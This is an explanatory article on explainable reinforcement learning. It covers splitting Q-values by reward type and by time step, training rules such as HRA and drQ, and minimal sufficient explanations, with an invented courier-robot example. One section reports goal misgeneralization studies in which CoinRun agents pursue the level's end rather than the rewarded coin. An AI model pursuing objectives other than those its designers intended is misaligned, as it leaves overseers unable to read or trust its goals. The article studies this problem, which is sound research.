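# Splitting a reinforcement learning policy by reward type and by time to show what the agent prioritises, and when

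## What a single value hides, and the ways to split it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Researchers have applied it to board games, Atari games, robots and telecommunications networks. Training usually produces a neural network, and nobody can see from its parameters why it picks one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give reasons a person can follow. Most agents already learn to predict the total reward still to come, and one family of explanation methods splits that prediction into parts.

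### The basic terms

At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes its situation (positions and speeds, a battery level, the pixels of a game screen), and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and returns a reward, a number that may be negative. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a finished game or a crash. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and training adjusts it to maximise the total reward the agent collects.

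A designer writes the reward function, which sets the reward for each event. It is often a sum of several named parts, here called reward types. The reward function for the video game Dota 2, for example, has more than ten, including net worth, kills and deaths.

Most agents give a reward less weight the later it comes. A reward *h* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *h*, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29.

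The Q-value of an action puts all this together. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}r_{h}\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\right]$$

Here *r* with the index *h* is the reward at step *h*, and 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. Some agents take whichever action has the highest Q-value. Others choose actions with a separate network and use value predictions, made by a network called the critic, only during training. This difference affects what we can claim from an explanation.

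### A courier robot

In an invented example small enough to work out by hand, a courier robot with a low battery has a parcel to deliver. It receives a movement reward of −1 per step while the episode runs, +30 for delivering the parcel, and −20 for a flat battery, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

The robot starts at step 0 and can go straight to the customer or stop at a charger first. If it goes straight to the customer, the battery runs flat at step 2 with probability 0.3; otherwise, the robot delivers at step 3. If it stops at the charger, it earns no reward for charging, but the battery never runs flat and the robot delivers at step 5.

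The Q-value of setting out on the direct route is 7.23, and that of setting out for the charger is 13.03, so an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value goes to the charger. An ordinary agent of this kind computes only those two numbers when it makes the choice. Someone who saw only these numbers could not tell that the robot carries a parcel, or whether the charger has the higher value because it makes delivery certain or because it avoids the penalty. They also could not tell that the direct route is risky. Its Q-value is an average over runs that end in delivery and runs that end in a dead battery, and no single run earns exactly 7.23.

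### What the total leaves out

First, a single Q-value doesn't show which kind of reward the agent expects. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing-game car that swerves. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal, which earns a reward, or to avoid the penalty for crashing into an obstacle. Swerving has the higher Q-value in both cases, so the Q-value alone doesn't distinguish them.

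A single value also hides when rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone in a small grid world. The drone can go down, past four coins worth 1 point each, or up, to a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The drone collects 4 points either way, so the difference comes entirely from the discount. These similar values don't show that the points from the coins arrive one at a time, while those from the chest arrive all at once at the end.

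The algebra makes the loss plain. Write $R_{h,k}$ for the average amount of reward type *k* that arrives exactly *h* steps after the action. When the reward function is a plain sum of its types, a result from Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, reduces to

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}\sum_{k}R^{\pi}_{h,k}(s,a)$$

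An agent's expected future rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each reward type and a column for each future step, with every entry already discounted. The Q-value is the sum of all the entries. Each row adds up to the component value of that reward type, and each column adds up to the contribution of that step. Infinitely many tables have the same total, so the table can't be recovered from the Q-value alone, as Towers and colleagues point out for the split over time. This kind of explanation therefore needs predictions that an ordinary agent doesn't make, which requires either training a network to make them or estimating them from runs of the policy.

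Even the full table holds averages, so it would show the chance of a flat battery on the direct route only indirectly, as a penalty smaller than 20.

### Four ways to split

Methods differ in what they cut up, and each answers its own question.

- By reward type: which kinds of reward does the policy stand to gain or lose after this action?
- By future step: when do those rewards arrive?
- By phase: into which stretches does an episode fall, and what is the agent busy with in each?
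- By inferred goal: if an observer has only the behaviour to go on, what objective would make sense of it, and does that objective change along the way?

Splits by reward type and by future step both divide the Q-value itself, so the parts of each split must add up to it. The two can be combined because one divides the rows of the table and the other divides the columns, and the formula above does both at once. Juozapaitis and colleagues already described their split by type as complementary to splits over time.

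Phases and inferred goals summarise what an agent does over a stretch of time. There is no total that their parts have to match, so they lack the easiest check on whether they are right. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), the methods most similar to phase methods group similar states into clusters to describe a policy's long-term behaviour. Saulières (2026), in a survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted only 13 works that explain a sequence of actions, compared with 176 that explain a whole policy and 90 that explain single actions. He suspects that the field inherited this imbalance from research on classifiers, where there is only a single decision or a whole model to explain.

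### Four meanings of "the agent prioritises X"

People who read such a split usually want to conclude something like "at this point the agent prioritises its battery", which can mean at least four things.

1. X has a large weight in the reward function. This is a fact about what the designer wrote, and it holds before any training.
2. X makes up most of the expected return, the discounted reward that the policy will collect on average from here.
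3. X decides between two actions: leave out what X contributes to each, and the other action comes out ahead.
4. The network internally represents X and pursues it, so that it picks actions because they lead to X.

These often all agree in a simple task, but they can differ, and each difference has a clear example.

Start with the weights. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the reward as a weighted sum of components and prove that the Q-value inherits the same form:

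$$R(s,a)=\sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A component's contribution to the value depends on both its weight and how much of it the policy can expect to collect. A huge weight on an event that never happens under the policy adds nothing to the return. The weight also depends partly on how the designer writes the reward. The courier's delivery can be a reward of 30 with weight 1 or a reward of 1 with weight 30, and the robot will behave the same. (MacGlashan and colleagues set every weight to 1 unless they say otherwise.) Comparing weights is therefore informative only if the components share a scale. A recent analysis of football players' decisions, *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), also separates the two factors, using one set of numbers for the tactical features expected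 to accumulate after an action and another for how much each feature counts. Both works warn that changing the weights while holding the learned values fixed re-scores the existing behaviour, and does not predict what an agent would do after training on the new weights.

A reward component can also make up a large share of the return without deciding what the agent does. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three reward components, one of which contributes a large value but has almost no effect on the choice, because the agent receives nearly all of that value whichever action it takes. In the courier example, the battery penalty contributes nothing to the charger route's value, because the battery never runs flat on that route, but avoiding the penalty still counts in the route's favour. Ranking reward types by their share of the 13.03 would therefore put the battery last despite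 its effect on the choice.

The reward component that decides the agent's action can also change from one moment to the next. In one recorded run of a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the reward for moving forward dominated the penalty for falling almost throughout. The penalty dominated when the robot was close to toppling into a pit, and again when it got stuck and could no longer advance, after which the policy favoured standing still over falling. The reward function stayed the same for the whole run, so an observer could not have identified either moment from it.

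### When the network pursues something else

The largest difference is between all the reward-based meanings and the claim about what the network pursues, yet writers in the field readily move from one to the other. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats an agent's rewards as "a proxy for the goals", and Saulières writes that with a split by reward type it is "sufficient" to look at the type of reward the agent seeks to maximise. That is roughly fair as a claim about which reward type decides a comparison of Q-values, but it can be badly wrong as a claim about goals.

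In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. The coin therefore has all the reward weight and makes up the whole return, so no other reward type could decide between two actions. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

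In a second experiment in the same work, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour lowered its discounted return.

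The critic did not reveal the acting network's goal either. Across 950 images from CoinRun levels, its predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. Splitting this critic's predictions into parts would have suggested a preference for walls that the acting network did not have. Agents that act directly on their Q-values cannot have this mismatch, though their Q-values can still be wrong in unfamiliar states.

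Varying the training levels changed the agent's apparent goal, even though the reward stayed the same. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when only 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. The same reward function can therefore produce a network that goes for coins or one that moves to the right.

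All of this evidence is behavioural. Langosco and colleagues concede that other objectives, such as heading for a tall wall, might also fit what they saw, and they used the passable wall to distinguish that objective from simply moving right. They did not locate a representation of "right" inside the acting network. Claims that a network internally pursues a goal remain hard to establish. They need tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the policy does and what its choices depend on.

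Charging the courier robot, like collecting keys in the maze, earns no reward and is useful only for what comes after. If the robot had trained only on days when its battery was low, it might have learned either to keep the battery from running flat or to visit chargers. On those days, both versions of the robot would behave alike and score 13.03, and every split of that score by type or by step would be the same. Their behaviour would first differ on a morning when the battery was full.

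## Choosing the reward types and training a value for each

Splitting a Q-value by reward type requires deciding which types to use and how to learn a component value (the Q-value for one reward type alone) for each. Choosing the types is easy for the courier robot, because its reward function already has three named parts. The direct route's Q-value of 7.23 splits into 15.31 for delivery, −3.22 for movement and −4.86 for the battery. The charger route's 13.03 splits into 17.71, −4.69 and 0, up to rounding. Most reward functions leave more room for choice, and a poor set of types can spoil an explanation before any training starts.

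### What makes a set of types usable

The parts must add up, at every step, to the reward the agent trained on. Otherwise, the component values add up to the Q-value of a different task. Infinitely many decompositions meet this requirement, as van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) note in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, give two that meet it but tell a reader nothing new. One gives each of *n* types an equal share of every reward, and the other gives every reward entirely to one type.

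So the types must also mean something to the person reading them, and many published splits had a different purpose. Van Seijen and colleagues wanted faster learning, so they looked for parts that each depend on only a few features of the state. In one test, an agent collects five fruits scattered over ten possible locations, and they used one type per location. That helps a network learn, but it would give a reader ten bars that all mean "fruit". *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) splits rewards by size, with separate channels for small, medium and large ones. This suits games like Ms. Pac-Man, where rewards range from 10 to 5,000, but a bar for "medium-sized rewards" would not tell a reader what the agent is trying to achieve.

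Types can be too coarse. If the courier's designer merged movement and battery into one type called "costs", the direct route would show −8.08 and the charger route −4.69. The charger route would look better, but nobody could see that it loses more to movement and that its whole advantage comes from the battery. A similar problem occurs in the simulated motorway in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). The driving agents have separate types for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. A crash subtracts 3 points and ends the episode, but it has no type of its own, so no bar on the chart shows how much of an action's value comes from avoiding a crash.

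Too many types are also a problem. Ms. Pac-Man has over 150 objects, and a chart with one type per object would be unreadable. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that a long list of types can overwhelm people, and they propose a way to pick out the few that settle a choice, which the next section covers. They still preferred a fairly fine split for Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a rocket. Its reward has a crash penalty, a landing bonus, penalties for using fuel in the main and side engines, and a "shaping" reward that the designer adds to guide learning. Because "shaping" describes the designer's intention rather than what the rocket does, they split it into separate types for the rocket's angle, leg contact with the ground, distance from the pad and speed.

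Overlap is harder to spot. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) discusses Monster-Treasure, a small grid game in which the agent gains 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for hitting a wandering monster. One bad split puts half the treasure reward into the monster type. A worse one adds an arbitrary function of the agent's position to one type and subtracts it from the other. A chart could then show +100 and −95 for an action worth 5, even though neither number would correspond to anything in the game.

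Some reward functions are hard to split because parts of them are multiplied together. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a language-model agent that calls software tools and trains on four reward components. These improve on a simple pass-or-fail reward, which would give the same zero for a wrong tool, wrong parameters and a breach of regulations. But one component, correctness, is the product of three scores, and a wrong tool makes it zero. The average of a product can't be worked out from the averages of its factors. If two scores are each 1 in half of all runs and 0 in the rest, their product averages 0.5 when they always succeed together and 0 when they never do. Correctness therefore has to stay a single type, and its bar can't show which of the three scores failed.

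### Letting a language model find the types

The reward types are often unlabelled in the reward code. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find them. The system answers plain-language questions about a trained agent and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in several roles. The coder role receives the reward function's Python code and a description of the environment. It writes a new function that returns one number per type, plus a list of short names for the types. If the new function crashes, a debugger role suggests a fix and the coder tries again.

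They tested the system on a plant with four connected water tanks, where the agent sets two pumps to keep the lower tanks at target levels. The reward at each step is

$$r_t=-\left[100\,e_{1,t}^{2}+100\,e_{2,t}^{2}+\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert^{2}\right]$$

where *e* with the index 1 or 2 is the gap between that lower tank's level and its target, and *u* is the pair of pump settings, all rescaled to a common range. This is an easy case, because the formula comes apart at its plus signs into an error for each tank and a penalty for sudden pump changes. Asked what the agent was trying to achieve at 4,000 seconds, the system answered that it was first reducing the large error in the second tank and would then balance all the objectives.

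Kim and colleagues report error rates for other tasks, but not how often a rewritten reward function split the reward correctly. On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right explanation tool 96.6% of the time without worked examples and 97.5% with them, while GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest variant they tried, scored 85.0% and 88.7%. They also counted how often the coder failed to write alternative control policies, repeating each of ten requests seven times. An evaluator checks the coder's work, but the prompt they print for it covers only alternative policies.

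Anyone can do part of the missing check by running the old and new functions on the same recorded steps and comparing totals. This would catch a rewrite that dropped the pump penalty but not one that swapped the names of the two tanks, so a person still has to check the rewritten code against the names. Crashes are less of a worry because they are obvious. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) found that reward code written by language models often failed to run because of undefined variables or a broken template. The method with the fewest such failures asked the model only to set coefficients.

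### Learning the types from the total reward

Sometimes no code is available and the only record is a total. Grimm and Singh train a network to divide each reward *R* among *n* learned types:

$$R_i(s)=R(s)\cdot\frac{e^{F_i(s)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{F_j(s)}}$$

The fractions are positive and add up to 1, so the parts always add up to the total. To steer the network away from useless splits, they look for types that an agent can collect separately. For every type *i* they train a policy $\pi_i$ that pursues only that type. Then they measure $U_i^{\pi_j}$, the expected discounted amount of type *i* that the policy for type *j* picks up. In its basic form, the network maximises

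$$J=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i}(s)-\sum_{i\neq j}U_i^{\pi_j}(s)\right]$$

The left-hand sum grows when each type of reward is worth pursuing. The right-hand sum counts against the split because it grows when an agent pursuing one type also collects another by accident.

In a 5×5 grid with a reward in each corner, one run with four types gave each corner its own type. Another run put all four corners into one type, and a third put three corners in one type and the remaining corner in another. The first split had the highest *J*, so Grimm and Singh trained four splits for each experiment and kept the one with the best score. They also tried the method on three Atari games, where it gave nearly all of each reward to a single type. On a scale where 1 means no sharing, the averages ranged from 0.940 to 0.995. Those types mostly corresponded to regions of the screen. They also clipped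 all Atari rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which removes every penalty, and penalties are often what a reader most needs to see.

Another weakness of the formula is that all the parts are zero when the total is zero, because each part is a fraction of the total. In Monster-Treasure, an agent that is hit by the monster just as it reaches the treasure receives 2 − 2 = 0, so the formula gives the same result as if nothing had happened.

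Lin and colleagues designed RD2 differently, and it can separate rewards that arrive together. Its network predicts each part of the reward directly from that part's own selection of features, which in this example are the coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure. Training encourages the parts to add up to the total reward, and the selections to be small and different from each other. Although the network was trained only on total rewards, it predicted 1.92 and −1.84 when the treasure and the monster coincided, close to the true 2 and −2. With this design, however, the parts no longer add up exactly to the total reward. These two sum to 0.08 instead of 0.

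A learned split is never the only one that fits. Adding any function to one part and subtracting it from another leaves every total unchanged, so more reward data can't show which version is right. The choice depends on what the method is built to treat as a natural type. In the grid with four rewarded corners, every reward depends on the same feature, the agent's position. Looking for types that depend on different features therefore gives no basis for separating the corners, but looking for rewards that can be collected separately does. The researcher also fixes the number of types in advance, and the types come out without names and in no particular order. Naming them was easy in the Atari game UpNDown, where one of RD2's outputs gave about 3 when the agent hit a flag and another gave 2 when it jumped on a car, but it's harder in most games. The reward code is a better source of types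 if the researcher can get it.

### Three rules for the next action

Once the types are fixed, each needs a value. Start with agents that act on their Q-values. After taking action *a* in state *s*, the agent receives a reward $r_c$ for each type *c* and arrives in a new state *s′*. Each component value then moves a little way towards a target, which is the expression in the brackets:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

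The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the value estimate towards its target. The target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of future reward. Estimating future reward requires a next action *a′*, and the main training rules differ only in how they choose it.

For example, suppose the agent can go left or right in the next state. Going left is worth 10 of the first reward type and none of the second, written (10, 0), and going right is worth (0, 8). Assume there is no discounting and the step into that state earns no reward. The agent adds the two values for each action, gets 10 for left and 8 for right, and goes left.

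The oldest of the three rules comes from Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They give each reward type its own subagent, which reports its values for every action to a central arbitrator, and the arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. Each subagent learns by Sarsa, a rule that uses the action the agent really takes next:

$$y_c=r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a_{t+1})$$

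Russell and Zimdars report that this leads to an optimal policy overall, whereas letting each subagent run ordinary Q-learning on its own reward does not.

Sarsa has a drawback for explanation because its values include the effects of the random actions an agent takes to explore during training. If the agent goes right one time in ten, the targets average (9, 0.8), although after training it will always go left and collect none of the second type. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the rules on CliffWorld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where agents choose among four moves and, late in training, still pick at random one time in ten. A random pick in a cell beside a cliff goes over the edge with probability 1/4, so the agent falls on 2.5% of the steps it spends there. At −10 per fall, that lowers the cliff value by 0.25 per step, even though the trained policy never falls.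 Exploring less would reduce this error, but an explanation also needs values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent learns those by trying them.

Van Seijen and colleagues let each type choose its own best next action in their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA):

$$y_c=r_c+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_c(s',a')$$

In the example, the first type's value is highest for going left and the second's for going right, so the values passed back are (10, 8). No policy can obtain both, because the agent can't go both ways. This is the consistency problem, and it affects behaviour as well as explanation. If the agent could take a sure 15 one step earlier, under HRA it would turn that down for an apparent total of 18 (10 + 8), and then collect 10.

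Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted a rule from research on teams of agents and called it decomposed-reward Q-learning, or drQ. It first finds the single action with the highest total, then uses that action for every type:

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{k}Q_k(s',a'),\qquad y_c=r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})$$

Now both types use left, and the values passed back are (10, 0), which is what the trained agent will collect.

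| Rule | Next action in the target | Values passed back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-decomposition with Sarsa, exploring one time in ten | The one the agent takes | (9, 0.8) on average | 9.8 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | Each type's own best | (10, 8) | 18 |
| Decomposed-reward Q-learning | The best for the total | (10, 0) | 10 |

The same mistake shows up in a real run. In CliffWorld, reaching a treasure worth 15 ends the episode, and there is also gold worth 10. An HRA agent standing directly below the treasure repeatedly tried to move right, where there was a wall, until the episode ran out. The treasure values were similar for all four moves, since an agent seeking only treasure could hit the wall and step up afterwards. The gold value was higher for every move except stepping up, since an agent seeking only gold could still walk back and fetch it. The total for hitting the wall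 therefore included both the treasure and the gold, while the total for stepping up included only the treasure. These totals stayed the same at each step, so the agent kept choosing the wall.

Adding up the bars would not have exposed the problem. HRA defines the agent's total as the sum of its component values, so the two always match. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a version that averages over all next actions, as if the agent moved at random:

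$$y_c=r_c+\gamma\sum_{a'}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\,Q_c(s',a')$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. These component values do describe a single policy, and they add up to its true Q-value. But that policy wanders at random, while the agent picks the highest total. In the fruit game, this version of HRA got the better results of the two. Its values would be a poor guide to which fruit the trained agent was about to collect.

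Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that their target generally won't produce an optimal policy. They accepted that in exchange for faster learning, which took their agent past human scores in Ms. Pac-Man. The rule becomes a problem when people reuse it for explanation, as Septon and colleagues did for the agents in their user studies, updating the output for each type individually. They checked on the motorway task that splitting the reward did not harm learning, but a good driving score is little evidence that the separate values are accurate. Their bars show the numbers on which the agent bases its choice, but don't reliably show what it will go on to collect, which is how a reader will probably interpret them. The agents trained with RD2's learned types avoid this problem because, according to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), they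 use the best action for the total, as drQ does.

### What is proved, and what neural networks lose

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's component values converge to the true component values of the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, visits each pair infinitely often, and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace.

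Half of the result is easy to see. Adding the targets over all types gives

$$\sum_c\left[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\right]=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The right-hand side is the target of ordinary Q-learning, so the total converges for the same reasons. Convergence is harder to prove for the separate components, because the best action keeps changing early in training and the standard proof doesn't apply. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that it does apply after a finite number of updates. Roughly, once the totals are accurate enough, the best action in each state stops changing, and each component then estimates how much of its own reward a fixed policy collects.

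When actions tie exactly for the highest total value, the correct component values depend on how the agent breaks the tie. For example, left and right are both optimal if left is worth (10, 0) and right is worth (0, 10).

Fatemi and Tavakoli seem to contradict the theorem. Their algorithm also uses one best action for all channels, and they prove that the total converges, but they say that a channel's value has no meaning of its own, such as an expected return. They are right that a channel doesn't solve the equation for the best achievable amount of its own reward. It doesn't have to, though. For a fixed policy π, each component satisfies

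$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

and this makes it the expected return from type *c* under that policy, which is what an explanation needs. Their warning does apply during training, while the policy is still changing.

The guarantee no longer holds with neural networks. The deep version, drDQN, has a separate output or a separate network for each reward type. It learns from stored experience and computes its targets with an older copy of the network, using the action with the highest total value under that copy. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared its component values in CliffWorld with exact values calculated from the known map. Over five runs, drDQN and the Sarsa version both ended with almost no deviation, so the distortion from exploration was evidently small there. HRA's deviation stayed large.

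That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about deep networks. The CliffWorld networks were linear, with one input per grid cell, which van Seijen and colleagues note is equivalent to a table. The test is therefore very close to the case the theorem already covers. For Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used a network with a hidden layer of 64 units. The drDQN and Sarsa agents learned to land safely, while HRA's policy kept getting worse. Safe landings show that the totals rank the actions well enough, but not that each value is accurate, because an error of +5 in the fuel value and −5 in the landing value would cancel in the total and not affect the landing.

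When two actions have nearly equal total values, a small estimation error can change the component values a lot. Suppose left is worth (10, 0) in the two rewards and right is worth (0, 9.9). An error of 0.2 in one total is enough to reverse the choice in the target. The total then barely changes, but the components passed back switch from (10, 0) to (0, 9.9), so a chart that showed the agent pursuing the first reward would show it pursuing the second. Fatemi and Tavakoli warn that even a small estimation error in a channel with a large weight can overshadow the other channels. With a weight of 100, an error of 0.05 becomes 5.

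### Agents with a separate critic

Many agents, especially those that control robots, have too many possible actions to compare one by one, so a separate policy network chooses the action. For these actor-critic agents, MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output per reward type and train each output on its own target:

$$y_c=r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

The policy network then learns to choose actions that raise the weighted sum of these outputs. They report no loss in overall performance.

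The consistency problem doesn't come up here, because all the outputs use the one next action that the policy network supplies. Some actor-critic algorithms, including Soft Actor-Critic, which Kim and colleagues used for the water tanks, give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the critic's value includes that bonus, the bonus needs its own reward type, or the component values won't add up to the critic's total. If the agent acts at random during training but always takes its most typical action once deployed, the component values describe the noisier training behaviour, as they do with Sarsa. As in CoinRun, the outcomes to which a split critic gives high value can also differ from the ones the policy network steers the agent towards.

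### Fitting component values to a finished policy

Often the agent already exists and nobody wants to train it again. Component values can still come afterwards, because once the policy is frozen there is no best action to search for. The averaging target that van Seijen and colleagues used for random moves carries over if the frozen policy's own probabilities replace the equal chances:

$$y_c=r_c+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_c(s',a')$$

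In practice, the work goes like this:

1. Write a reward function that returns the parts, and check on recorded steps that they add up to the original reward.
2. Run the frozen policy and record the parts. Now and then, force an action that the policy wouldn't take, so that the data cover the alternatives.
3. Train a new network on the target above, with one output per type. The policy itself stays as it was.
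4. From a sample of states, run the policy again and compare what it collects with what the network predicts.

With a good simulator, the new network is optional, because rollouts can estimate each component value directly. In a rollout, we start from the state in question, force the action, let the policy carry on, and add up the discounted rewards of each type. The average over many rollouts is the estimate. Kim and colleagues run the policy forward in a simulator to avoid retraining. Their approach follows earlier work that simulates the most probable future, which can differ a good deal from the average. On the courier's direct route, the most probable run ends in a delivery and gives 21.87 for delivery and 0 for the battery. The true averages are 15.31 and −4.86, so a chart of that run alone would not show the risk. One run is enough only when the policy and the environment are both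 deterministic.

Values fitted afterwards can also be accurate and still fail to explain a choice. Suppose the courier had taken the direct route because it overestimated that route's value at 14. Correctly fitted values would total 7.23 for the direct route and 13.03 for the charger, which the courier rejected. The fitted values describe the consequences of each action, but the courier acted on its own mistaken estimate. Anyone presenting fitted values for an agent that acts on Q-values should therefore show the agent's own totals next to them.

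Many language models learn by reinforcement without a critic, so they have no value prediction to split. *ToolRLA*, for example, uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model produces several answers to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. However, candidate reward types often exist already. Besides *ToolRLA*'s four components, *Towards Autonomous Business Intelligence via Data-to-Insight Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent whose step rewards are sums of named terms, including one for the length of its reasoning and one for new insights.

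In principle, the rollout method also works for a language model that uses tools. The state is the prompt plus everything the model and its tools have produced so far. You can estimate the value of a tool call by inserting it, letting the frozen model finish the task many times, and averaging each reward component over the runs. The tools have to allow a restart from the same point, and each run takes as much compute as finishing the task. Rare penalties take many runs to estimate accurately. *ToolRLA* sets its compliance penalty at 10 so that it outweighs all the positive components. If a certain call led to a violation in 1% of runs, its compliance value would be −0.1 before discounting, and after 100 runs the standard error would also be about 0.1. Reducing the error to a tenth of the value would take about 10,000 runs for one action in one state.

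## Reading which reward type decides an action

A choice between two actions depends on how much each component value differs between them. Looking only at the largest value can't explain why the courier robot takes one route and not the other, because delivery has the largest value on both.

| | Delivery | Battery | Movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Via the charger | 17.71 | 0 | −4.69 | 13.03 |
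| Direct | 15.31 | −4.86 | −3.22 | 7.23 |
| Difference | +2.41 | +4.86 | −1.47 | +5.80 |

(The differences come from unrounded values.) The battery makes about twice as much difference between the routes as delivery does.

A reward type that adds the same amount to the value of both routes does not change the difference between them, however large that amount is. If the designer adds a bonus of 50 for the first step of every trip, the bonus makes up 79% of the charger route's new value of 63.03, but the robot chooses as before.

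### Differences and the smallest sufficient set

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row of the table a reward difference explanation, or RDX. For a chosen action $a_1$ and an alternative action $a_2$, it has one entry per reward type *c*:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry favours the chosen action and a negative entry counts against it. The entries add up to the chosen action's lead, which is 5.80 here.

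An agent with ten reward types has ten such entries for every pair of actions. To shorten the list, they define a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, which consists of a set of positive reasons and a set of negative ones. First, add up everything that counts against the chosen action:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}\left|\Delta_c\right|$$

The positive set is the smallest set of reasons that outweighs all of this:

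$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

where *C* is the set of all reward types. If several sets of the same size qualify, the one with the largest sum wins, and alphabetical order settles any ties that remain. You can find the set by adding positive reasons from the largest down until they exceed *d*.

The negative set shows why the positive set needs all its members. Take the sum of the positive set without its smallest member, then find the fewest negative reasons that outweigh it:

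$$v=\sum_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c,\qquad \mathrm{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v$$

Ties again go to the larger total, then to alphabetical order.

For the courier, *d* is 1.47, the extra movement penalty. Battery and delivery each exceed *d* on their own, so the tie-break picks battery, the larger of the two. Battery is then the only member of the positive set, so removing it leaves *v* = 0, which movement exceeds. The explanation is therefore "battery, despite movement".

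If no reward type counts against the chosen action, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty. Read literally, their formula would still return the largest positive reason, because it requires a sum greater than zero and an empty set sums to zero. Code that implements the formula has to handle this case separately.

### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

It is tempting to conclude that the robot would have gone straight to the customer if not for the battery penalty. The numbers don't support that. Without the battery entries, the charger route still leads by 0.94, because delivery also favours it. A reward type decides a choice, in the sense that leaving it out would reverse the choice, only if its own difference is larger than the whole lead:

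$$\Delta_c>\sum_{k}\Delta_k$$

The battery contributes most to this choice, but its 4.86 is less than 5.80, so it does not decide the choice alone. The MSX gives one sufficient set and does not show whether there are others.

Now make movement four times as expensive, at −4 per step. The movement difference grows to −5.86 and the charger's lead shrinks to 1.40. Neither battery nor delivery can now outweigh movement alone, so the MSX needs both of them, and each is larger than the lead. Leaving out either one would send the robot straight to the customer. The battery penalty and its component values are the same as before. (All these figures only re-score the robot's existing behaviour.)

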